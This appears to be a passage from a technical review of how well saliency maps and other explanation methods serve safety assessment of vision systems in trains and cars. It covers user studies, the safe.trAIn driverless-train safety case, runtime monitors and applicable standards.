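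No common benchmark seems to score saliency maps, prototypes, concept vectors and sparse features on the same driving model. FunnyBirds covers only the classification of rendered birds. Tao and colleagues come closest for road scenes, with eleven tasks based on 300 annotated images, but they compare only sparse autoencoders and related methods. The tasks test whether features match labels such as "car" or "red light", not whether the features affect the model's driving. The best method had an average F1 score of only 0.35 when a single feature or group of features had to locate cars, large vehicles, roads or traffic lights. One type of autoencoder rebuilt the activations less accurately than the standard type but matched the labels better, so accurate reconstruction did not guarantee meaningful features.

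## Whether explanations help people judge a model

The tests so far compare an explanation with a network, an image or the effect of a change, but they don't involve the person who has to use the explanation. A computed metric cannot settle whether a map is useful, because that also depends on what the person wants to find out. Suppose a network sometimes confuses the speed limits 30 and 80, and relies on the first digit for both. A faithful map highlights the first digit whether the answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't help anyone spot the mistakes. The same map would help someone check whether the network relies on a sticker below the number.

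Researchers measure usefulness by giving people a task and scoring their answers. Some tasks are about the network:

- Predict which class the network will choose.
- Decide whether a particular output is wrong.
- Find out whether the network relies on a bias, such as a caption in the image.
- Estimate how often the network is right.
- Choose the better of several networks, or say how strongly to recommend one.

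In other studies, people classify the images themselves and use the network's output or map as an aid.

### What 68 user studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, found through a February 2024 literature search. Of these, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. Among those 47 studies, 55% reported a benefit, 30% reported harm and 70% reported no effect. The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can report different results for different conditions. They also do not measure the size of the effects, and only 53% of all 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

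| Task | Effect of saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Find a bias or fault | The most consistent benefits |
| Predict the network's output | No study with benefits throughout |
| Predict whether the network is right | Helpful in two studies, not in two others, and only for wrong outputs in a fifth |
| Say how strongly to recommend a network | Weaker support for biased networks, but no full rejection |
| Classify everyday images | No convincing benefit |
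| Classify difficult images | Usually no benefit, even for doctors and sonar experts |
| Learn to tell similar categories apart | Consistent benefits |

Müller attributes this pattern to the fact that saliency maps show only locations, so they help when the answer follows from where the relevant pixels are. In one set of experiments where people had to predict a network's output, maps helped them learn how it distinguished two similar kinds of leaf, but not how it confused two similar species of fox. The fox maps probably looked much the same for right and wrong answers.

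Whether saliency maps help people judge a model depends on the kind of fault. In one study, the maps helped people give lower ratings to networks that relied on spurious correlations, but not to networks with wrong training labels or randomized weights. A user study with a planted spurious correlation therefore tests saliency maps on the kind of fault where they help most.

Explanation maps helped people judge the network mostly when its output was wrong, but helped them classify images themselves only when its output was right. In one medical study, maps led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images.

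Saliency maps can also make people agree with a network more often, whether or not it is right. In a made-up example, a network is right on 90 of 100 images, and an assessor accepts 80% of right and wrong outputs alike. The assessor accepts 72 right outputs and rejects 2 wrong ones, so 74 judgments are correct. If maps raise the acceptance rate to 90%, the assessor accepts 81 right outputs and rejects 1 wrong one, so 82 judgments are correct. The assessor's accuracy has improved, but the number of network mistakes caught has halved. A study meant to inform safety decisions should report the number of mistakes caught separately from accuracy.

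The choice of explanation method and the quality of the maps had surprisingly little influence. People who estimated ages from photographs of faces did equally well with normal and distorted maps. A better map cannot improve the result if the task doesn't depend on the map, but faithfulness still matters when it does. In a visual inspection task that depended on location, people did worse with misplaced highlights than with no highlights.

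### The same maps scored by metrics and by people

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared metrics directly with people's answers. They explained a ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME, and scored the maps on seven metrics. They also divided graduates in information and communication technology into three groups, one for each method, and analyzed answers from 166 of them.

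For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps. They estimated how often the network recognizes the class, then predicted which of six other photographs it would classify correctly. The table gives the error of the estimate in percentage points.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Importance inside box | Metrics won | Error of estimate | Wrong predictions |
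|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.127 | 39% | 2 | 18.1 | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.069 | 44% | 4 | 20.3 | 39% |
| LIME | 0.128 | 41% | 1 | 21.3 | 40% |

Guided backpropagation scored best on most of the metrics, but people did best with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's lead was significant over both guided backpropagation and LIME for the estimates, but only over LIME for the predictions. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so neither indicated which maps worked better.

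The display may have favored Grad-CAM. Its maps appeared over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's appeared over a faint one and guided backpropagation's appeared alone, although every group also saw the originals. More seriously, every group saw maps, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the three methods helped. A network of this type classifies about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the chosen photographs were typical, a participant who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about 24% of the time.

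Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit regulatory audits and safety-critical applications because of its metric scores, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Their suggestion is hard to accept because guided backpropagation failed the randomization tests.

They also checked whether people made better estimates for the classes whose maps had better metric scores. Better deletion and localization scores each went with better estimates for two of the three methods, as expected. Contrary to expectation, less stable maps went with better estimates for Grad-CAM and LIME. The study used 12 classes, and its statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so it probably overstates how certain these relations are.

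One of the seven metrics may also be scored backwards. Entropy and sparseness both measure how concentrated a map is, yet they rank the three methods in opposite orders. This would make sense if a high sparseness score meant a concentrated map, as with the Gini index, rather than a diffuse one, as the study assumes. Guided backpropagation would then score best on five metrics, and the metrics would disagree even more with the user study.

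### Resemblance to human gaze

Some researchers have instead compared saliency maps with where people look. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, used street scenes from the driving dataset BDD-100K. An eye tracker recorded the gaze of 49 people as they searched 160 images for cars, trucks and buses, and of 27 people as they searched another 160. Participants pressed a key when they thought they had found every vehicle, then clicked on a blank screen where they remembered the vehicles being. For each image, the researchers combined the points where people's eyes had rested and blurred them by about one degree of visual angle to get a gaze map.

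They measured the similarity of a saliency map *a* and a gaze map *b* with the Pearson correlation:

*r* = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*) / √[Σ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ (*b*ᵢ − *b̄*)²]

Here *ā* and *b̄* are the average scores of the two maps. Suppose an image has four regions: a child's head, the child's body, the rails and the gravel. The gaze map scores them 6, 4, 2 and 0, and a saliency map scores them 5, 5, 1 and 1. Both averages are 3, so *r* = 16 / √(16 × 20) = 0.89. If a second network relies mainly on the rails and gravel, a faithful map might score the regions 1, 1, 5 and 5, so *r* = −0.89.

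The gaze map is the same for both networks because people's eye movements do not depend on either network. Resemblance to gaze therefore measures how plausible an explanation is, not how faithful it is to the network. The second map scores badly because it shows that its network is unusual.

Liu and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests on the gaze maps, treating them as explanations. For two image classifiers, gaze maps from separate recognition and explanation tasks did worse than Grad-CAM maps. For two vehicle detectors, gaze maps usually scored better than the gradient-based maps on insertion, even though the participants knew nothing about the detectors.

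The study concludes that people and detectors may use similar features. A simpler explanation is that people searching for vehicles look at vehicles, and that blurring a map can by itself improve its removal score. Across individual images, a map's resemblance to gaze correlated only weakly with its insertion score (0.09 for one detector and 0.18 for the other) and not significantly with its deletion score.

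They then built a method with eight adjustable values, some of which control smoothing, and tuned it to make its maps resemble human gaze. For classifiers, the maps generally became more plausible but slightly less faithful. For detectors, the maps improved in both plausibility and faithfulness, except on deletion with Faster R-CNN. Such tuning can be helpful, but it favors maps that resemble human gaze even when the network does not work like a person.

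### How people judge missed pedestrians

In the XRAISE project, Müller studied how people judge a person detector for trains, in three experiments with 33 lay participants each. Every participant saw 48 sequences of ten images from OSDaR23 and RailGoerl24. Red highlights marked the people a detector had supposedly found. There was no real detector, and the highlights were placed by hand to control its apparent mistakes. A video explained that the detector's only task was to find people and that it could not judge danger. Participants rated its performance from 0 to 100 and explained their ratings in writing.

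The table shows results from the first experiment. "In the path" means that a passing train would hit the person.

| What the detector did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Found everyone | 95.0 |
| Missed someone easy to see | 53.9 |
| Missed someone hard to see | 66.2 |
| – in the path, less than 40 meters away | 36.3 |
| – in the path, more than 80 meters away | 62.3 |
| – outside the path, less than 40 meters away | 68.6 |
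| – outside the path, more than 80 meters away | 81.9 |

The missed person's position had the largest effect, despite the instruction. Distance alone cannot explain this, because at similar distances the detector still lost 20 to 32 points more for missing people in the path than for missing people outside it.

The ratings combine how well the detector finds people with how much harm a miss could do. It makes sense to worry more about a person on the track, but an auditor who rates this way might prefer the worse of two detectors because its misses happened to be on the platform. Participants also gave no extra credit for difficult detections. Most started from full marks and subtracted points for mistakes.

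The way participants were asked also changed their ratings. For obvious misses, the average rating was 69.0 when participants judged each image separately, but 53.9 when they judged the whole sequence. An audit with a pass mark would have to specify which type of rating to use.

In the second experiment, false alarms received better ratings than misses (78.8 compared with 65.3). Outside the train's path, this difference was significant only within 40 meters.

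### Do people notice what a concept explanation gets wrong?

These highlights showed only what the detector had found. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) tested explanations that also gave reasons for a system's output. Another 33 lay participants judged a simulated system that labeled 60 railway scenes as dangerous or not. For each scene, they saw a heat map and a "concept", five snippets from other images that supposedly showed what the system had recognized. The examples in the table are for a scene with a person walking on the tracks, and the ratings are averages over all scenes.

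| Type of concept | Content of the snippets | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalization | People on tracks doing different things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking in different places relative to the tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Participants rated the two types of concept about the same, although Müller had expected them to value generalization. A system that recognizes danger whatever a person on the tracks is doing may have understood the situation better than one that mistakes walking for standing. Participants mentioned what the person was doing in fewer than 40% of their descriptions of imprecise concepts, so some may not have noticed the actions. Others noticed that the snippets varied but criticized this. The instructions did not tell participants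 that generalization can be desirable.

Participants noticed when a concept lost the relation to the tracks, but they also cared a great deal about the decision itself. When they agreed that a scene was dangerous, an irrelevant concept lowered the rating from 90.8 to 44.3. This was still slightly higher than the rating for a precise concept with a false "dangerous" label (40.7). A system that makes the right decision based on something irrelevant, such as someone's clothes, could therefore do better in such an audit than one that uses relevant concepts but wrongly labels a safe scene dangerous.

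### What train drivers look for

Recognizing danger is much harder than finding a person. In *Beyond object identification*, Müller and Schmidt (2024) showed 33 train drivers 15 still images taken from the train's perspective. The drivers rated how dangerous each situation was, explained why, and described what would make it more or less dangerous.

The drivers rated the danger of several people on a platform at 1.9 out of 10 on average, and that of a person walking between the rails at 7.9. A person detector would output "person" in both cases. The drivers rated an abandoned pram on the tracks at 8.0, although no person was visible, and several expected the mother to come running. A person detector would be correct to report nothing there, even though the situation is dangerous.

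Of the 11,741 statements from the interviews, 11.1% concerned people's movements and actions, 9.6% concerned who the people were, and 7.1% concerned their mental states, such as whether they had heard the train. Drivers inferred mental states from small cues. A safety vest suggested that someone knew the rules, and a hood in bright sunshine could make a driver suspect that the person intended suicide.

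These shares do not show how much each cue matters in the cab, because Müller and Schmidt deliberately used still images to make drivers describe movements they normally just see. But the interviews show that a faithful explanation of the label "person" can cover only a small part of the risk.

### Lay participants and safety assessors

At least 62% of the studies in the 2024 review used laypeople, while 9% used experts in the subject of the images and 6% used AI experts, so it is unclear how well the results apply to professional safety assessors. Unlike the train drivers, the lay participants in the rail experiments relied mostly on position and said little about actions or mental states. The task may explain part of this difference, since the drivers judged a situation and the lay participants judged a machine.

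Experts can also be misled, as the doctors' false diagnoses show. In a simple classification task, AI experts gained no more from saliency maps than laypeople did. Müller expects AI experts to pay more attention to what a detector can do, and railway experts to focus even more on danger, but the experiments did not compare these groups.

Studies with laypeople are therefore good for discovering possible misunderstandings, but not for estimating how often assessors would have them. Assessors can also examine more images, consult test results and request further experiments. To test directly whether explanations help assessors, researchers could give them several detectors, some with planted faults, and count the faults they find and the sound detectors they reject, with and without explanations. Some detectors should have more than one fault, because interviews covered by Müller's review suggest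 that even professional developers may stop searching once a few saliency maps have revealed an apparent problem.

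## Explanations as evidence in rail and road safety assessment

Before a train with a vision system can carry passengers, its developers must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a specific use. From 2022 to March 2025, the German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, worked on a safety case for a driverless regional train. Three TÜV inspection companies were among its partners. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes how the project drew the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The diagram starts with a broad claim, such as "the track detector is robust", and splits it into narrower claims until a measurement can support each one.

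### A failure target of 1%

The project's overall aim was a train as safe as one with a human driver. In *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025) translates this into a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1%. A "demand" is a situation in which the system has to detect something, such as a person on the track. The project treats the PFD as one minus recall:

PFD = 1 − recall = missed / (detected + missed)

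If a test has 1,000 scenarios with a person on the track and the system detects 985 of them, the PFD is 1.5%, which is too high. This calculation doesn't use saliency scores. Two systems with the same hits and misses have the same PFD, even if one recognizes people by their shape and the other by their safety vests.

Explanations can still help assessors check the assumptions behind an estimated probability of failure on demand (PFD). A system must pass 299 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its PFD is below 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. This holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real operation. If a detector relies on safety vests and most people in the tests wear one, the result will be too optimistic. An explanation that revealed this reliance would give the assessor a reason to distrust the 1% bound, but it could not provide a better one.

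Zeller bases the safety case on five kinds of evidence: the development process, redundant detectors, an understanding of why the system works, tests, and monitoring in operation. Explanations mainly contribute to the understanding of why the system works, which is used to check whether it gives the right results for the right reasons. Zeller considers a full explanation of the whole system infeasible, so the project explained individual components.

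### Finding weaknesses during development

Explanations have to meet the lowest standard during development, because if developers test every suspicion a saliency map raises, a misleading map only wastes their time. The relevant benchmark measure is how many planted faults people find with the maps, and user studies report the most consistent benefits for this kind of task. But the most concrete findings about safe.trAIn's person detector came from two tools that do not compute saliency maps.

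*safe.trAIn* (Weiß, Drabek and colleagues) describes both. The first, Semantic Performance Discrepancy, uses the image-and-text network CLIP to label each pedestrian by attributes such as age, clothing and posture. An algorithm then searches for combinations of up to four attributes for which the detector does much worse than average. CLIP's labels were fairly good for age and gender but less reliable for accessories and posture, so some of the weaknesses the algorithm finds may not be real.

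The second tool, ScrutinAI, lets an analyst filter test images by such attributes and inspect the detector's hits and misses. Weiß and colleagues applied it to a development version of the person detector, using images from the public railway dataset RailSem19. The detector found 849 of 4,995 pedestrians (17%) and produced 69 false alarms. The 83% miss rate is not an estimate of the whole system's PFD, because many of the pedestrians were tiny and the train was meant to combine several detectors and sensors.

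The inspection was more informative than the total. The detector missed people in crowded streets, and sometimes found one person but not another standing beside them. Some false alarms occurred on railway equipment, and Weiß and colleagues attribute these to spurious correlations. Others occurred because annotators and the detector drew boxes differently. The analysts suggested excluding inner cities from the conditions in which the system may operate.

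ScrutinAI also produces a score for the safety case:

score = hours inspected / hours expected, or 0 if the analyst finds an unacceptable weakness

Twenty of 40 planned hours without such a finding would give a score of 0.5. The person detector scored 0. A score of 1 would show that someone had looked for long enough, but not that they would have recognized a fault. Having them inspect detectors with planted faults would test whether they could recognize one.

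### Checking for shortcuts before approval

Using a map to argue that a network has no shortcut is more demanding, because if the map misses a shortcut, its absence from the map counts as evidence of safety. Safe.trAIn tried two methods. The first computed a saliency map for the network that marks the track, kept the pixels above a threshold, and measured their intersection over union with the annotated track. Zeller presents this only as a baseline for later work and a way to "spark discussion". Like other localization metrics, it can penalize a network for using relevant pixels outside the annotation, such as those beside the rails, which the network may need to find the rails' edges.

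The second method, TCAV, uses concept vectors to measure how often a small shift toward a concept raises a class score across many images. For the class "obstacle", the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" got identical scores. Zeller takes this to mean that the network responds to a context the two concepts share. If that context is the rails, the scores are little evidence of whether the network recognizes people. Zeller also notes that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting TCAV scores or setting thresholds.

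Weiß and colleagues found that the project had very few measures of explainability at the start, so they compared four candidates, including Grad-CAM and SHAP, by criteria such as effort and expected benefit. They then asked the partners in an anonymous survey which would help most. The project did not use a benchmark to choose its explanation methods, and Weiß and colleagues report that there is no established way to decide how many measures are enough.

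For this use, a benchmark would have to include networks with and without a known shortcut, as the watermark experiment with cats and dogs did. It would have to count both missed shortcuts and false alarms, such as rejecting a sound traffic-sign network because it uses the background.

### Investigating an incident

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, names root cause analysis after incidents as a new use of explanations in railways. The paper does not test whether explanations identify the true cause of an incident.

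Investigators need a map that is faithful for the particular image they are examining, so a good average score is not much help. They may also need to explain why a model missed a person, a case the pedestrian audit did not cover. A suitable benchmark would contain failures with known causes, including misses, and measure how often each method identifies the cause.

Unlike a system that must react immediately, investigators can change the suspected cause in the image and run the network again, provided the train stored the original sensor data and the exact version of the network.

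### Warnings during operation

An explanation could also serve as an alarm if its map looked different whenever the network was about to make a mistake. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (January 2026) tested this on German traffic signs, using small pixel changes calculated to make a network misread a sign.

The method, NoiseCAM, compares two methods related to Grad-CAM, one that gives each channel a single weight and one that weights every cell separately. It subtracts the second set of weights from the first and treats the difference as a sign of manipulation. The table compares NoiseCAM with the single-weight map alone and with a simple alarm based on the network's confidence. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random manipulated image gets a higher warning score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

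| Warning signal | ROC-AUC | Manipulated images detected | All images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseCAM | 0.52–0.53 | 32–45% | 52–53% |
| Single-weight map | 0.50–0.55 | – | 49% |
| Confidence | 0.78–0.83 | Over 90% | 57–67% |

According to the study's summary, NoiseCAM identified about 53% of manipulated images, but in the detailed results this is roughly the share of all images it classified correctly. It detected fewer manipulated images as the manipulation got stronger. For some signs, including "road work" and "keep left", its ROC-AUC was near or below 0.35, so it usually rated harmless images as more suspicious than manipulated ones.

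The confidence alarm was clearly better, but still far from usable. Its figures imply false alarms on more than half of the harmless images, assuming equal numbers of both kinds. This was partly because the threshold was the median score of harmless images with random noise, so about half of such images would trigger an alarm by design.

The maps may still have been faithful despite the poor result. In the examples shown, the map of a manipulated image stayed on the sign, as a faithful map should if the network still uses the sign but misclassifies it. The test covers only one small network and images of 32 × 32 pixels, so larger images might give better results. Any explanation used as an alarm would need a benchmark that measures how well it separates failures from normal operation at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Methods that take a minute per map would be too slow for this use.

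Other monitoring proposals do not depend on saliency maps. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) suggests a separate monitor that checks a detector's pedestrian predictions. In safe.trAIn, Fraunhofer developed PROWL, which builds a prototype for each expected kind of object from 5 to 10 example images and flags anything that resembles none of them. On recordings from a test track, it flagged a shopping cart and a car on the rails. However, it also flagged a small signal that was missing from the list of expected objects. These were individual examples, so they do not show how often PROWL would stop a train unnecessarily.

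The EU project SAFEXPLAIN worked on similar checks for cars, trains and spacecraft. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the work up to March 2024, lists three questions for a monitor:

- Does the input differ from the training data?
- Can the model make trustworthy predictions for this kind of input?
- Does the image contain enough information, or do objects overlap too much?

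None of these requires a saliency map. In October 2025, SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released two software libraries. One runs varied versions of a network on altered copies of an image so that developers can compare the outputs. The other is called "explainable and traceable", but its description emphasizes a software structure that follows safety standards. The libraries support redundancy and traceability more than the use of explanation maps as evidence.

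### The inspectors' verdict

Siemens and TÜV Rheinland judged the evidence on explainability differently. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) list "lack of explainability" among the concerns that existing methods can sufficiently address. They consider other concerns unresolved, such as rare situations and the gap between synthetic and real images. They also say that thresholds often require expert judgment.

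Röhrig's (2025) final report for TÜV Rheinland, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, is more critical. It finds parts of the safety argument unconvincing, including the choice of thresholds, the range of tests, and the use of heat maps, whose interpretation is highly subjective. Röhrig and Walter's (2025) summary concludes that explainability remained limited for both the components and the whole system. The inspectors' view is better supported, because a method can produce a score without establishing which score is good enough.

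Röhrig and Walter also say that some tools for testing the AI were insufficiently qualified. The full report and TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* state instead that the project did not examine whether its tools were suitable. In either case, the gap also applies to explanation software. The error in the Captum library, which made one method highlight irrelevant inputs, could mislead an assessor.

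The system was not ready. Röhrig reports insufficient detection performance, and TÜV NORD says the system did not reach the required range of 600 meters. However, the project never aimed for a finished product. It did not aim for a complete safety case either, according to Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*. Both TÜV companies consider the general approach promising if developers carry it out more thoroughly.

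They also agree that assessing AI relies less on checking compliance with fixed rules and more on expert judgment. TÜV Rheinland describes an extra chapter in the safety report, nicknamed "Section 2½", for known dangerous faults that developers could not fix without causing new ones. A good explanation could help an assessor judge how far such a fault extends. But in the experiments, lay participants judged a detector partly by how much danger a missed person was in, which suggests that expert judgment needs testing too.

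### What standards and the law require

No rail or road standard discussed in these reports sets a minimum faithfulness score. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, marks AI as "not recommended" for all four safety integrity levels, which rank safety functions by how rarely they may fail. Röhrig explains that developers can still use AI if they justify it for the specific application, but no ready-made set of measures satisfies a given level. The general railway standards for the whole system still apply.

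For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, describes how to build a safety argument for AI. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that it does not specify the safety requirements an AI system must meet. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives cross-industry guidance on AI in safety functions. Its more detailed successor, TS 22440, was still under development in September 2026, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*.

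The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI with safety-critical functions as high-risk. A summary by Hochschule Düsseldorf, another safe.trAIn partner, lists data quality, robustness, transparency and conformity assessment among the requirements for such systems. The Act's transparency article requires that users can interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, but it does not require saliency maps or a test of their faithfulness. The Act as adopted applies these requirements to trains and cars only indirectly, by requiring the European Commission to take them into account when it writes new rules under existing rail and vehicle law.

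Alstom's paper says that these laws and standards do not yet give clear guidance for safety-critical railway AI, and that the industry currently uses AI only where safety does not depend on it. It argues that the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation is to use a model simple enough to understand directly, such as a decision tree. Such models may work for some railway tasks, but finding people in camera images is much harder. Weiß and colleagues considered replacing a neural network with a form of decision tree and expected clearly worse performance.
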